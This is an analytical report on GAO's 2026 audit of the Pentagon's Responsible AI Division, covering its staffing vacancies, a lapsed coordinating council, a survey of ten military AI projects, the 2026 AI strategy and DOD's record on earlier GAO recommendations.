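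CDAO's website nonetheless promises, "We do not develop or deploy AI capabilities unless they are aligned" with the ethical principles. This may be true of the products CDAO builds itself, but CDAO had no measure that could support the claim for the department as a whole.

The January 2026 AI strategy directs the department to use metrics that, according to GAO, assess how new AI capabilities affect the mission. A targeting system could score very well by helping a unit find more targets faster, even if nobody had tested it in the terrain where the unit used it.

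## Interviews and survey: what military components reported

Staff in the military components apply DOD's guidance to actual systems, so they were well placed to notice if the Responsible AI Division was too small to help them. GAO interviewed officials from some components and surveyed ten. In the published accounts, no component attributes a problem to the division's vacancies. Officials did say that a coordinating council had stopped meeting and that projects followed the guidance unevenly.

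### The months without a Working Council

CDAO officials acknowledged to GAO that the Responsible AI Working Council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, a gap of roughly eight to ten months, according to Bot Mutiny. How much the components lost depends on how often the council had met before, which the available accounts don't include. It would have missed at least seven meetings if it had met monthly, but might have missed only two or three if it had met quarterly.

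The council's first job was to write the Pathway by a fixed deadline. After Hicks signed it, the council's main job was to help dozens of offices carry out their tasks and learn from each other, which was vaguer and easier to put off.

Officials from four components told GAO that during the gap they ran into Responsible AI problems that "would have benefited from collaboration". In one of two examples Bot Mutiny gives, officials at the Joint Staff, which supports the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and works with all the services, had trouble coordinating work under the Pathway. Suppose a task called for common AI training for commanders. At a council meeting, one officer could show every service a draft and hear most of the objections in an hour. Without the council, that officer would have to find the right person in each service and reconcile their replies by email.

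The Air Force was building its own governance structure, the people and rules that determine, for example, who approves a new model and who reviews it again after an update. Its officials said they had difficulty learning about other components' practices. At least eight other components had set up an oversight body or begun to by the time of GAO's survey, so the Air Force was probably working through some questions that others had already settled.

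Neither example includes a consequence, such as a delayed system or a fault that testers missed. It is also unclear whether the officials raised collaboration themselves. If the auditors asked whether more of it would have helped, few people would have said no. The Air Force could also have called the Army directly or tried the Responsible AI Community of Interest, though that group may not have been active either.

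The Joint Staff's example matters more for the department's plan because it concerns the Pathway itself. Offices that could not coordinate would probably finish fewer tasks, and the number of finished tasks did stop rising at about the time the council stopped meeting. But the number was still the same in April 2026, eight months after the meetings resumed. If the lapse in meetings had been the main obstacle, offices should have finished at least a few tasks by then, unless CDAO's list was out of date.

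### Why the council could lapse again

The council still has no charter setting out its roles, its responsibilities or how often it meets, and GAO concluded that it "is at risk of lapsing again".

A charter for such a council would normally name a chair and an office to organize meetings, list the members, set out what they can decide, and require a minimum number of meetings a year. Without a charter, the council meets when whoever runs it finds time, and a component that wants a meeting has no rule to cite. If a charter required quarterly meetings, members would know after three months without one that CDAO had missed it, and they could complain to its chief.

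CDAO has done something similar before. According to GAO's follow-up on an earlier review, CDAO shared guidance in March 2024 that describes an annual process for checking whether its AI strategy needs an update. Someone at CDAO therefore has to consider the question every year, however busy the office is.

A charter would make a missed council meeting a failure that other offices could see, instead of a quiet decision inside CDAO. It would not guarantee compliance, as the Pathway was late despite its written deadline. It would also do little if members sent junior substitutes or had nothing they wanted to discuss.

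The first lapse became public only because GAO was conducting an audit, so people outside the department would probably not hear of a second for some time. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reported that experts were urging the Pentagon to share more information about the renamed office with the public, as CDAO had done in the past.

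### Whether the lapse was a staffing problem

EconoTimes reports that GAO linked the lapse to competing work on the generative AI toolkit and the government-wide effort on AI risk management. GAO treated collaboration and workforce as separate challenges and did not attribute the lapse to the vacancies, so any connection to staffing is an inference.

The inference is reasonable because a larger staff can pursue more priorities at once. Someone has to set the council's agenda, get the right people to attend, record what they agree to do and check later whether they did it. If a program manager had been available, the division could have kept the meetings going while its chief worked on the toolkit.

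But running the council would probably take only a few days a month, and even a team of three can find that time for something its chief considers important. The lapse therefore suggests that CDAO's leaders did not consider the meetings very important, at least compared with the toolkit.

The timing also casts doubt on the staffing explanation. The council stopped meeting before the hiring freeze and before the departures from CDAO that DefenseScoop reported in 2025. It resumed in August 2025, after many of those people had left and in the same month that DOD moved the office. The division probably had no more staff when the meetings resumed than when they stopped.

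Something else must have changed. Work on the toolkit may have eased by then. GAO's audit, which began in September 2024, may also have given officials a reason to restart the council, though this is a guess.

The staff shortage probably made the lapse more likely but wasn't its main cause. Requiring quarterly meetings would have done more to prevent it than hiring a fourth employee.

### What ten projects reported

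GAO also surveyed ten components between 12 June and 14 August 2025, asking each about a single use case. Five were the military services (the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force and Marine Corps), three were agencies (the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency), and two were commands (Special Operations Command and Cyber Command). The survey did not include the Joint Staff, so the interviews and the survey covered partly different organizations.

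According to NPR, the projects included tools to identify targets on the battlefield, process surveillance and improve tactical decisions. One official answered the survey for each project. The survey ran almost entirely while the council was not meeting, although GAO's case summaries include information up to March 2026.

The table combines the results that Bot Mutiny, EconoTimes and NPR reported.

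| Subject | Favorable answers | Other answers |
|---|---|---|
| At least one step to apply the governance tenet | 10 | 0 |
| Oversight body set up or begun in guidance | 9 | 1 |
| Steps taken in guidance toward oversight activities | 7 | 3 |
| Continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | 7 | 3 did not know |
| Operational risks identified | 6 | 4 had not identified any |
| Requirements that match the Responsible AI tenets | Not reported | 4 said there were none |

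The components did best on governance, but governance results are also the easiest to achieve. "In guidance" means that a document sets up the oversight body or describes its activities, and "begun" could mean that someone had started a draft. An oversight body can also exist on paper for years and do nothing. During the months when the Working Council did not meet, DOD would still have answered "yes" to a survey question about whether it had such a council.

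Nine components had taken steps on oversight bodies, but only seven had done so on oversight activities. If the nine include all seven, two components had created a body, or started to, without working out what it would do. The accounts do not break down the answers enough to confirm this.

#### Requirements

The most important result is probably that four projects had no requirements matching the tenets. A requirement is a formal statement of what a system must do, which developers build to and testers test against. Software that finds armored vehicles might be required to detect a tank at two kilometers. A requirement based on the tenets might be that the software record every detection, so that investigators can later work out why it labeled a tractor as a tank. Without that requirement, the contractor has no obligation to build the record and may charge extra to add it later. Testers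 are also unlikely to notice that the record is missing.

In the two main accounts, EconoTimes writes that no requirements for the four cases matched the tenets, and NPR writes that the requirements weren't "aligned" with them. It seems more likely that the requirements didn't mention the subject than that they conflicted with the tenets, though NPR's wording could suggest a conflict. Some of the four teams may still have done careful work without a requirement.

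Teams that reported no requirements matching the tenets were probably not breaking any rule. Czyz, the GAO review's director, told NPR that the tenets come from a memo, not a department instruction, though the department had signaled that offices should implement them. She also said that some of the projects were at an early stage. A team still writing its requirements could truthfully answer that none of them matched the tenets, and might answer differently a year later.

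#### Monitoring

Three officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system's outputs after deployment. Monitoring matters because a system can get worse without anyone changing it. Software trained on summer images may start missing vehicles when it snows, and the unit using it might not find out until someone compares its output with what was there.

An official who answered "don't know" rather than "no" may have worked on development and never asked what the unit in the field would do, or nobody may have decided yet. Not knowing is less alarming for an early prototype than for a system a month from deployment, but in either case the official had not needed to know the plan for monitoring. Monitoring is also much harder to add late, because the system has to record the right data from the start.

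#### Operational risks

NPR's story highlights the six officials whose teams had identified risks in using their projects "in an operational environment". DOD wants its teams to find risks, so this is not necessarily bad news. Any system that picks out targets has operational risks, and a team that has listed them is in a better position than one that hasn't. It would be more informative to know what the six teams then did about the risks, but the accounts do not report it.

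The four teams that had not identified any are more of a concern. Their projects may have been at too early a stage or involved office software that can do little damage, or the teams may not have looked. The accounts do not link the answers to specific projects, so readers cannot tell whether any of the four was building a targeting system.

The counts also do not show how far the problems overlap. Four projects lacked matching requirements, three officials were unsure about monitoring, and four had not identified risks. At one extreme, the same four projects could account for all of these answers, which would point to a few weak or very new projects. At the other, all ten projects could have had at least one problem, which would point to a flaw in how DOD gets its guidance to the people who need it.

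### What a full staff could have helped with

Some respondents also described obstacles in their own words. The division could have done much more about one of these than about another.

Bot Mutiny reports a Marine Corps response that Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment. DOD keeps classified information on separate networks. A team building a classified targeting system can read the Responsible AI Toolkit on an unclassified computer, but it can't enter what the system does or where it fails. If the toolkit is interactive, it loses most of its value to that team.

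This is the gap that more staff could most plausibly have closed. The work would include adapting the tools to run on a classified network, getting security approval and keeping both versions up to date. A systems engineer and a program manager could do much of that, and the 2023 memorandum called for both skills. Even a document listing the Toolkit's questions, which teams could copy onto the classified network and fill in there, would have helped. The division would still have needed money and the cooperation of whoever runs the network. There is no evidence that anyone at CDAO tried to do this and failed for lack of staff.

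An Air Force response stated that industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. This problem is harder to fix, and it conflicts with the "traceable" principle. For instance, if a company will not disclose what images it used to train a model, the Air Force cannot check whether they included any deserts. It can still test the model on its own desert images, but it has to guess which conditions to test.

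DOD can best deal with this before signing the contract, when it can still ask for data rights or access for testers. The division could have written sample clauses, and CDAO was planning an acquisition toolkit for fiscal year 2025. But the division cannot make contracting officers insist on the clauses or companies accept them, and a company with a much better model than its competitors can probably refuse.

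DOD had also made it harder to learn which terms companies will accept. In a separate review of how agencies buy AI, GAO found that DOD and three other agencies had no policies requiring officials to collect lessons learned. GAO cited contract terms on data rights and testing requirements as examples of what agencies could have shared. One more employee in the Responsible AI Division could have gathered such examples by phone, but a department-wide rule would have worked better.

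The results on requirements, monitoring and risks fall between these two. An engineer from the division could spend an afternoon helping a project team draft three or four requirements or go through what might go wrong in the field. The officials who told GAO they wanted more access to expertise, or to staff who knew the guidelines, seem to have wanted this kind of help. It would have been most useful to teams at an early stage, when they could still change their designs easily.

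The division could not have done the rest of the job. Components write their own requirements and pay for their own monitoring, and only the unit using a system knows the terrain and the enemy well enough to judge many of the risks. The division also had no power to make the tenets binding. Some gaps needed little help to close. For example, an official who doesn't know whether a system will have monitoring can usually find out by asking the program manager.

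The Air Force had trouble getting other components' practices for its governance structure. Division staff could also have helped quickly here, by collecting the documents other components had already written and sending them to the Air Force. This would not have required a council meeting, and even three people could have done it, provided they knew the Air Force was asking.

### What ten cases can show

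GAO describes the survey as nongeneralizable, meaning that the results apply only to the ten use cases it covered. Those ten make up less than 3% of the use cases that DOD reported in February 2026.

GAO did not select the ten use cases at random, so the four without matching requirements cannot support a statistical estimate for all 378 DOD use cases. Even with a random sample of ten, the same result would give a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 74%, or 46 to 279 use cases.

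The choice of components and cases also affects the results. GAO took one case from each component, so a service with a hundred AI projects counts the same as an agency with five. The ten components are all military services, intelligence or threat-reduction agencies, or combatant commands. None is an agency that mainly handles logistics or payroll, where AI projects probably carry less risk and get less attention. If the components chose their own cases, they probably offered projects they were proud of, and their other projects may be worse.

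The answers are also self-reported, and the accounts do not describe GAO checking them against test records or contracts. Officials have an obvious reason to make their own projects look good, so their unfavorable answers are more believable than their favorable ones. An official who admits that no requirements match the tenets is probably telling the truth, but a promise of continuous monitoring may only be a hope. The request for more expertise deserves a little more caution, since officials lose nothing by saying they would welcome more help.

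Despite these limits, the survey shows that in 2025 several DOD teams were working on AI without requirements that reflected guidance the department had issued four years earlier. This disproves any claim that all of DOD's AI projects followed the tenets, and it gives CDAO specific problems to look for in other projects. The Marine Corps response is especially useful for this because, if the tools were missing from the classified networks, other components with classified projects probably could not use them there either. CDAO could check this in a day.

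The survey is much weaker evidence about the vacancies. GAO sent it only once, and the size of the division at the time is unknown. There are no earlier answers from when the division had more people, and no comparison between teams that got its help and teams that did not. None of the reported questions would have revealed as much about the effect of the vacancies as asking each of the ten officials whether they had ever contacted the division and what happened when they did.

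## Policy documents: whether DOD still plans to staff the division

CDAO officials said they expected the vacancies to remain because of the restructuring. The shortage could be temporary, but leaders also use restructurings to decide which jobs they no longer want, so the seven positions may be eliminated. DOD has not published a staffing plan for the division, so the best evidence of its intentions is what its leaders ordered and which other posts they filled while the seven positions were vacant.

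### The August 2025 realignment

On 14 August 2025 Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg gave "authority, direction, and control" of CDAO to Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering. According to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg orders major shakeup in Pentagon's AI enterprise*, he wanted to put AI strategy, development and implementation under one official, tie research more closely to operations, decide who would run and fund the department's large AI platforms, and streamline management and oversight. None of these four aims concerns the safety of AI systems, and Feinberg added that all actions "must accelerate, not impede" the fielding of AI.

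The move reversed a 2021 decision. CDAO's predecessor had started out under the department's Chief Information Officer, but Hicks had the new CDAO report directly to the Deputy Secretary because she wanted it "empowered", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). The paper called the 2025 move "an effective demotion".

For the Responsible AI Division, the main change was who could settle a disagreement with a component. Hicks had issued the tenets, signed the Pathway and supervised the CDAO. If the Navy was late with a task in 2022, the CDAO could go directly to Hicks, who could order the Navy to act. Since August 2025, the CDAO has had to persuade Michael first, and he does not command the military services either. An overdue training guide would probably not reach an official who does. This matters more to the division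 than to a CDAO unit that builds software, because the division depends on other offices to do most of the work.

A defense official promised that CDAO would continue "all current statutory responsibilities", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon moves AI office under R&D, raising fears it's 'demoting AI'* (2025). The promise does little to protect the division's staff, because their ten positions came from a 2023 memorandum. The tenets and the Pathway are also based on documents that DOD's leaders can change without asking Congress.

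The best-known critics of the realignment feared that it would slow the Pentagon's adoption of AI. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who founded CDAO's predecessor, told Breaking Defense that moving an office away from the top of the department sends the force the message "This isn't a priority". Michael Horowitz, a former DOD policy official, called the demotion "pretty risky" because the Pentagon was already slow to adopt AI widely. Any loss of standing for CDAO would also hurt the Responsible AI division, though neither critic was defending its staff.

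Horowitz also said success depended on AI having enough momentum within the services not to need a powerful central office. By the same test, a central staff of three may be enough for Responsible AI if the components already build the tenets into their projects. GAO's survey, taken just before the realignment, suggests that several did not, since four of the ten projects had no requirements matching the tenets.

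Congress has changed a DOD office's reporting line before. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into DOD, also once reported to the research and engineering chief, and senior officials reportedly thought that this "impeded its influence". Congress then required the unit's director to report directly to the Secretary. The Congressional Research Service listed a similar requirement for CDAO as an option, though it would not fill any of the division's jobs.

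### The January 2026 strategy

Feinberg gave Michael 60 days to deliver a new AI strategy. Hegseth signed it on 9 January 2026, almost three months after that deadline. He directed the department to become an "AI-first" warfighting force in a six-page memorandum to all its senior leaders, the Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War (Department of War, 2026). Offices were to redesign their processes as if today's AI had existed when they first set them up, rather than just add AI to existing work.

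Hegseth told CDAO to "re-focus" on seven "pace-setting projects". One, Swarm Forge, pairs elite units with technology companies to find new ways of fighting with AI. Another, Agent Network, develops AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. A third is GenAI.mil. Each project has a single leader, who must show progress every month to the Deputy Secretary and Michael.

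The strategy's main deadlines run from the date of signature.

| Deadline | What Hegseth ordered |
|---|---|
| 30 days (8 February 2026) | Components name at least three projects to follow the seven, and send CDAO catalogs of their data |
| 30 days (8 February 2026) | Service chiefs and combatant commanders each designate an AI Integration Lead |
| 60 days (10 March 2026) | Components submit plans for hiring and developing AI talent |
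| 90 days (9 April 2026) | CDAO sets benchmarks for the "objectivity" of AI models |
| 180 days (8 July 2026) | The acquisition chief puts "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services |
| Six months (9 July 2026) | The seven projects give first demonstrations with their intended users |

Hegseth also wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. He did not mention the Pathway, the AI Ethical Principles or the Responsible AI Division, and he set no deadline for anything in the Pathway. Three of the division's positions were filled as of February 2026, the month of the first deadlines, when CDAO's leaders had many other things to deliver.

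The strategy gave CDAO more power in one area, access to data. CDAO can now direct the release of any department data to a cleared user with a valid purpose, within security guidelines, and an office that refuses a CDAO data request has seven days to justify the refusal to Michael. So the department can give CDAO real leverage over the components when it cares enough about the result. CDAO has no similar power for Responsible AI, and a component that ignores a request for its overdue Pathway task has no seven-day deadline to explain why.

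Another provision could weaken the existing guidance. Hegseth created a "Barrier Removal Board" under Michael that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by law, and he listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to fast fielding. Most of DOD's Responsible AI guidance is not law, so the board could presumably waive a Responsible AI review if a project leader argued that it was holding up a system. There is no public record of the board doing so, and some reviews should probably be dropped, such as a form that duplicates information in two others. But the division was supposed to promote testing as well as remove barriers, and it now works under an official with much more power to remove barriers than to promote testing.

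### What "Responsible AI" means in the strategy

The strategy has a section titled "Clarifying 'Responsible AI'", followed by the slogan "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". In that section, Hegseth gave orders about which models DOD should buy but did not define "Responsible AI".

The first rules out models with "ideological 'tuning'" that makes their answers less truthful. The second requires models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. A usage policy sets out what an AI company's customers may not do with its product. A company might, for example, forbid customers to use its model to choose targets. Under the new contract language, the company would have to permit that use if it was lawful.

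In 2020, "responsible" referred to limits that DOD placed on itself through the AI Ethical Principles. The 2022 Pathway presented these principles as a way to get AI into service faster. Hegseth's section is instead about removing limits that suppliers place on DOD.

The two meanings are compatible. DOD could buy a model with no restrictions on lawful use, test it thoroughly for one job, keep records of what it does and give its operators an off switch. There is also a serious argument for wanting a model without those restrictions. A commander would not want a company's terms of service to block a lawful operation halfway through, and an elected government has a better claim than a company to decide how the military uses its tools.

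But allowing "any lawful use" does little to establish whether a system works. Suppose software for spotting armored vehicles mistakes one tractor in twenty for a tank. Using it may be lawful if a trained analyst checks every detection, but the contract language would not reduce the error rate. The "reliable" principle is meant to address such errors.

Friction is more likely in two places, one of which is the "equitable" principle. Correcting for bias is usually different from ideological tuning, but a program manager who reads the strategy quickly might confuse them. If a face-matching tool makes more mistakes with some groups than others, fixing this makes its answers more accurate, which is what Hegseth asked for. An engineer or ethicist in the division could settle the point with a page of guidance.

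The 30-day target for new models is harder to reconcile with the "reliable" principle. A team that uses a commercial model to summarize intelligence reports might need three weeks to check that the next version does not invent sources. If a new version arrived every two months, the team would spend over a third of its time retesting. It could automate many of the checks, skip some updates or accept less testing. Hegseth's general instruction points toward less testing, because he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

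The older documents still seem to be formally in effect. Hegseth did not rescind the principles or the Pathway, and GAO still treated the Pathway as assigning responsibilities as of January 2026. But Hegseth told CDAO to make all existing AI policy guidance consistent with the strategy, without giving a date. Someone therefore has to read the Pathway's 64 tasks, the Toolkit and the other guidance, and decide what to keep. That is a fair amount of work for people who know the material, so DOD has a practical reason to hire some of them even if it ultimately wants less guidance.

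### The department's case for a small central staff

No DOD official seems to have argued in public that three people are enough for the division. But officials have defended the wider reorganization, and the best case for leaving the jobs empty has to draw on that defense.

Stanley, CDAO's chief, said that the Maven Smart System helped identify and coordinate attacks on 13,000 targets in 38 days during US strikes on Iran, or about 340 a day, according to GovCIO Media's *DOW Restructures AI Enterprise to Accelerate Battlefield Innovation*. He wants the same gain in speed across the whole department and urged service members to "Go break stuff, make it better". Andrew Mapes, CDAO's deputy chief, told Federal News Network that the realignment had made AI "more prominent" and that CDAO could concentrate on delivering tools now that it no longer had to maintain its own business office.

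This reflects a different theory of how AI becomes trustworthy from the one in the Pathway. Hegseth wants to give operators AI, collect their feedback within days and release improvements. If that works, a central office that writes guidance in advance is less useful, because the users find the faults.

The adoption figures give this some support. Michael said that 80,000 DOD personnel used commercial AI tools in December 2025 and 1.5 million did by June 2026 (Rogelberg, 2026, *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*). The number of users grew almost nineteenfold while the division had about three employees, so a shortage of Responsible AI staff did not stop people from starting to use chatbots.

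The department can also point out that the components carry out the work, and that every extra person in CDAO is one fewer who could work beside the developers. Hegseth made a related complaint in January 2026, when he announced that a single chief technology officer would lead all innovation work. "Councils proliferate while accountability diffuses," he said, according to Breaking Defense. He meant innovation offices in general, but an official who shared this view would be unlikely to hurry to enlarge a division whose tasks include coordinating with dozens of other offices.

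The last part of the case is that CDAO has spread the work around, giving roles to its Policy Branch and its Capabilities and Development Branch. CDAO made a similar argument when it abolished its chief technology officer's directorate, which had received more than $340 million in fiscal year 2024. An official said the move had "minimal mission impact" because every other directorate had its own technical staff, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon’s AI office eliminates CTO directorate in pursuit of ‘efficiencies’*.

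Moving experts into delivery teams can work well. David Jin led CDAO's AI Assessment and Assurance division, then ran the rollout of GenAI.mil and later became acting deputy for business systems, according to CDAO's *Leadership*. Someone who has spent years testing AI should be good at spotting problems in a large deployment. But Jin also has a deployment to finish, and the testing division had to find another head.

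### The case for central support

GAO does not dispute the goal of speed. It wrote that DOD must develop AI responsibly "so that warfighters can quickly and confidently adopt it", which is also the Pathway's reasoning. CDAO made the same point on its website in 2026, after the new strategy came out. Its *Organization* page states, "Technology is useless without trust", and lists speed, trust and focus as the office's three priorities. A week after the realignment, the Council on Foreign Relations criticized it in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* and called the supposed conflict between fast adoption and responsible use a "false dichotomy".

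The growth in users is weaker evidence against this view than it looks, because people will try a tool without trusting it much if its mistakes are easy to catch and do no harm. Michael's example of a good use was a report to Congress that would take staff 200 hours to write but that AI could draft in about five. An official who reads the draft can catch most of the mistakes, and a bad paragraph harms nobody. About 57% of DOD personnel were still not using commercial AI in June 2026, and Rogelberg cites Brookings Institution research that lists low public trust among the factors slowing AI adoption across federal agencies.

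Learning from users works well when mistakes do little harm and are easy to see, but it works badly for a targeting system. The unit that strikes a vehicle may never find out that it was a tractor, in which case the developer gets no feedback. At 340 targets a day, a 1% error rate would mean three or four wrong targets daily, and waiting for users to report them would be a very bad way to find the fault. Testing in advance matters most for these systems, and CDAO is expanding them along with the chatbots.

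Efficiency is also part of the argument for central staff. If ten components each need a test method for AI agents, one good engineer at CDAO can write it once, while without that engineer each component will have to write its own or do without. The Air Force's trouble finding out what other components had done is a small example of this inefficiency. As officials described them to GAO, the two other CDAO branches can't fully substitute for these staff, because they handle policy and lessons learned, whereas project officials asked for people who could explain the guidelines to them. Responsible AI may not be the Policy Branch's main job either. CDAO's leadership page describes the policy deputy's team as focused on "driving" adoption, and that entry does not mention Responsible AI.

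On balance, GAO has the better argument about targeting and other dangerous uses, and the department has a fair one about office software. This suggests a small division that concentrates on the riskiest systems rather than trying to help everyone. Three people would still be few for this work, which calls for engineers, testers with security clearances and someone to coordinate the components.

### Delay or choice

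The documents do not settle whether DOD has decided against hiring, but there are some signs that it has only delayed. The ten positions were still authorized in February 2026, although CDAO had been willing to abolish another unit it did not want, its technology directorate. DOD also agreed with GAO that it should address the division's workforce needs. Hiring was also difficult. Michael told DefenseScoop in December 2025 that much of CDAO's good talent had left and that rebuilding was "really hard" because people with AI skills could earn so much in industry. Industry would compete for the division's engineers, though a program manager or an ethicist would probably be easier to find.

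There is stronger evidence that DOD chose to leave the jobs unfilled. In the January strategy, Hegseth ordered the whole department to use special hiring and pay authorities for AI roles, and he listed slow hiring among the blockers to remove. A month later, CDAO officials told GAO that they did not expect to fill the division's jobs. If hiring difficulties were the whole explanation, the officials would probably have said they were trying to fill them.

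CDAO also created new posts during the restructuring. Robert Malpass, the deputy for intelligence, said his role was created when Hegseth signed the strategy, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence professionals. By September 2026 the leadership page listed nine people, including one deputy each for warfighting, intelligence and enterprise work, the three areas into which the strategy divides its projects. Stanley has said the reorganization was meant to help the team reach its AI goals, AFCEA also reported. The restructuring therefore did not prevent appointments, and CDAO's leaders seem to have followed the strategy in deciding which posts to fill.

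In May 2025, Hegseth cut most of the authorized civilian positions at the Pentagon's weapons-testing office through an order that stated the number he wanted, so he clearly intended the office to be smaller. No such order is public for the Responsible AI Division. The testing cuts show that the department's leaders were willing to lose people who check whether weapons work, which makes it more plausible that they would leave similar jobs empty at CDAO. But the cuts are weak evidence about the division itself, because Hegseth may have had reasons for them that did not apply to a team of ten.

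CDAO's leaders most likely put other hiring first and never made a formal decision about the division. An official could then truthfully call the vacancies temporary for years. By November 2026, 15 months had passed since the restructuring, and a vacant position was no help to a project team that wanted an engineer during that time. A job advertisement for any of the seven positions would be good evidence against this explanation.

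### The Super Intelligence Office and its website

On 13 November 2026 DOD renamed CDAO the Super Intelligence Office. The change implements a 29 September executive order in which President Trump told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their official language, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026). The order defines the new term as existing law defines AI. It does not refer to systems more intelligent than people, which is what researchers usually mean by "superintelligence". Other agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, have also retitled their AI chiefs.

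The department said that existing programs, solicitations and partnerships would continue without interruption, so the renaming alone is poor evidence of whether it still plans to staff the division. The announcement does show what the office wants to publicize about itself. Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) describes the office's job as giving warfighters tools "at speed and scale". It mentions Maven and the department's data platform but not Responsible AI. Because the renaming order covers reports and policy documents, the division may also get a new name, and later records may list it under "Responsible SI".

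The website changes matter more. Vincent reported that by late November the leadership page listed only Stanley and Mapes. The Pentagon did not provide current details of the office's structure when asked. An anonymous source told her that the officer in charge of Maven had left that post and that several other senior roles were vacant. Savan Kong, DOD's first chief experience officer, accepted that new leaders reorganize but objected to the secrecy, saying that "removing that information does the opposite" of building trust.

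The redesign removed the deputy for policy, who may have supervised the division's chief, from the leadership page. CDAO's February 2025 chart appears to place Responsible AI under that deputy, though the layout is hard to read, and GAO later described the division and the Policy Branch as separate offices. The September version of the page had not listed a chief for the division, so the redesign did not remove one.

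That chart is now 22 months old and predates the realignment, the strategy and the new name. An outsider would now have to ask the Pentagon or wait for GAO to report to learn whether the division still has three employees, who leads it and whom that person reports to. Outsiders could once have worked out some of this from the website.

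## Audit recommendations: what GAO asked for and how earlier requests fared

GAO made two recommendations in October 2026, one about the Working Council and one about the division's staff, and DOD agreed to both. DOD has agreed to most of GAO's recommendations on AI since 2022, so its record of acting on them is a better guide to whether it will carry out these two than its agreement is.

### The two recommendations of October 2026

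GAO recommended that CDAO define the Working Council's roles, responsibilities and meeting frequency, and Bot Mutiny reports that CDAO is to do this by issuing a charter. Compliance is easy to check by reading the charter, and a two-page memorandum could be enough. But GAO left the meeting frequency to CDAO, so a charter that required one meeting a year would technically comply but do little to prevent another gap like the one that ended in August 2025.

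CDAO has some experience running a forum with written duties. The DoD OIG, the department's internal watchdog, reported that CDAO convened a working group on the department's 2023 AI strategy twice in seven weeks in spring 2024, with people from 44 DOD organizations. The group had a work plan, and CDAO officials expected it to report to a more senior council every year.

The workforce recommendation is much vaguer. GAO wants CDAO to "take action to address Responsible AI workforce needs" to help DOD meet its Responsible AI objectives. Neither GAO's summary nor the news accounts include a number of positions, a deadline or a type of action.

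DOD replied by email that it agreed with both recommendations, according to GAO text quoted by Bot Mutiny. EconoTimes reports that GAO lists both as open and has set no completion date.

DOD may still send a fuller answer. It took eight months after GAO's 2023 report on the AI workforce to produce a corrective action plan with dates. At the same pace, a plan for the division would arrive in June 2027.

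The email is weak evidence that anything will change, because agreeing with a recommendation does not commit anyone to a date or a budget. DOD also agreed with all seven recommendations in GAO's 2022 review of its AI strategies, and with the only one in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions*, which was about collecting lessons from AI purchases.

### Whether CDAO has to fill the seven positions

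GAO asked CDAO to address its needs, which almost certainly does not require hiring seven people. Hiring is the most obvious option, but CDAO could also move staff from its other branches, borrow engineers from the military services or pay contractors. It could also reassess how many people the division needs and what skills they should have. A new estimate might well exceed ten, because DOD chose that number in 2023 and the division has since taken on more work, including testing frontier models.

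GAO's past decisions support this reading. GAO closes a recommendation when it judges that the agency has met the recommendation's intent, even if by other means than GAO proposed. In 2022, for example, GAO asked for a plan to bring users onto the Joint Common Foundation, a shared platform for building AI. DOD wrote a roadmap, merged key parts of the platform into its Advana data platform, and later stopped supporting the Joint Common Foundation. GAO still counted the recommendation as implemented, partly because DOD's users had adopted other tools that met the same needs.

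GAO has also closed recommendations based on documents alone. In the same review, it asked for guidance that included key performance indicators for AI. DOD promised indicators in its 2023 strategy and described a process for measuring performance in its 2024 implementation guidance, and GAO closed the recommendation. Yet CDAO had no metrics for Responsible AI when GAO reported in 2026. GAO might therefore close the workforce recommendation on the basis of a careful staffing plan, before any new staff start work.

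A promise to write such a plan would probably not satisfy GAO. It kept its 2023 workforce recommendations open after receiving DOD's corrective action plan, because the department had not yet done the work. GAO would also be unlikely to accept a plan that only cut the ten authorized positions to three, because Czyz, the review's director, has called three people very few.

CDAO has one way around this, because the staff are supposed to help meet DOD's own "desired objectives" and DOD can change those. Hegseth has told CDAO to bring existing AI policy into line with the January 2026 strategy. If CDAO cut the Pathway from 64 tasks to 20 in the process, it could argue that three people were enough for the remaining tasks, and GAO might have to accept that.

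Where extra staff come from hardly matters to a project team. A Navy test engineer on loan for a year, with the right clearance, could do more for a classified targeting system than two newly hired program managers. But the organizations that lend staff can take them back.

### What DOD did about ten earlier recommendations

The table covers GAO's seven recommendations from March 2022 and the three from its December 2023 review of the AI workforce. The dates in the last column are DOD's estimates.

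| Year | What GAO asked for | What DOD did | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | More complete AI strategies | Issued a new strategy in November 2023 | Implemented |
| 2022 | Regular reviews of the AI strategy | Set up an annual review in March 2024 | Implemented |
| 2022 | A roadmap for the AI inventory | Produced one after a request from the White House budget office | Implemented |
| 2022 | Guidance with performance indicators | Described a process for measuring performance | Implemented |
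| 2022 | A plan for users of the Joint Common Foundation | Wrote a roadmap, then replaced the platform | Implemented |
| 2022 | Common AI terminology | Issued a memorandum on terms in September 2023 | Implemented |
| 2022 | Guidance on each component's role in joint AI work | Issued CDAO's charter but not the companion directive | Open; April 2027 |
| 2023 | Someone responsible for identifying the AI workforce | Sent GAO a plan in August 2024 | Open; March 2027 |
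| 2023 | A timeline for identifying the AI workforce | Set a target of September 2026 for part of the work | Open |
| 2023 | A personnel plan consistent with DOD's other plans | Revised the plan but kept inconsistent terms | Partly addressed |

DOD has acted on six of GAO's ten recommendations, a respectable result. It took most of that action within about two years of the 2022 report.

A document was enough to satisfy GAO on each of the six, and CDAO could write most of those documents itself. The open recommendations depend more on people outside CDAO. The services have to agree to their defined roles in AI work, and identifying the AI workforce requires changes to personnel records across the department.

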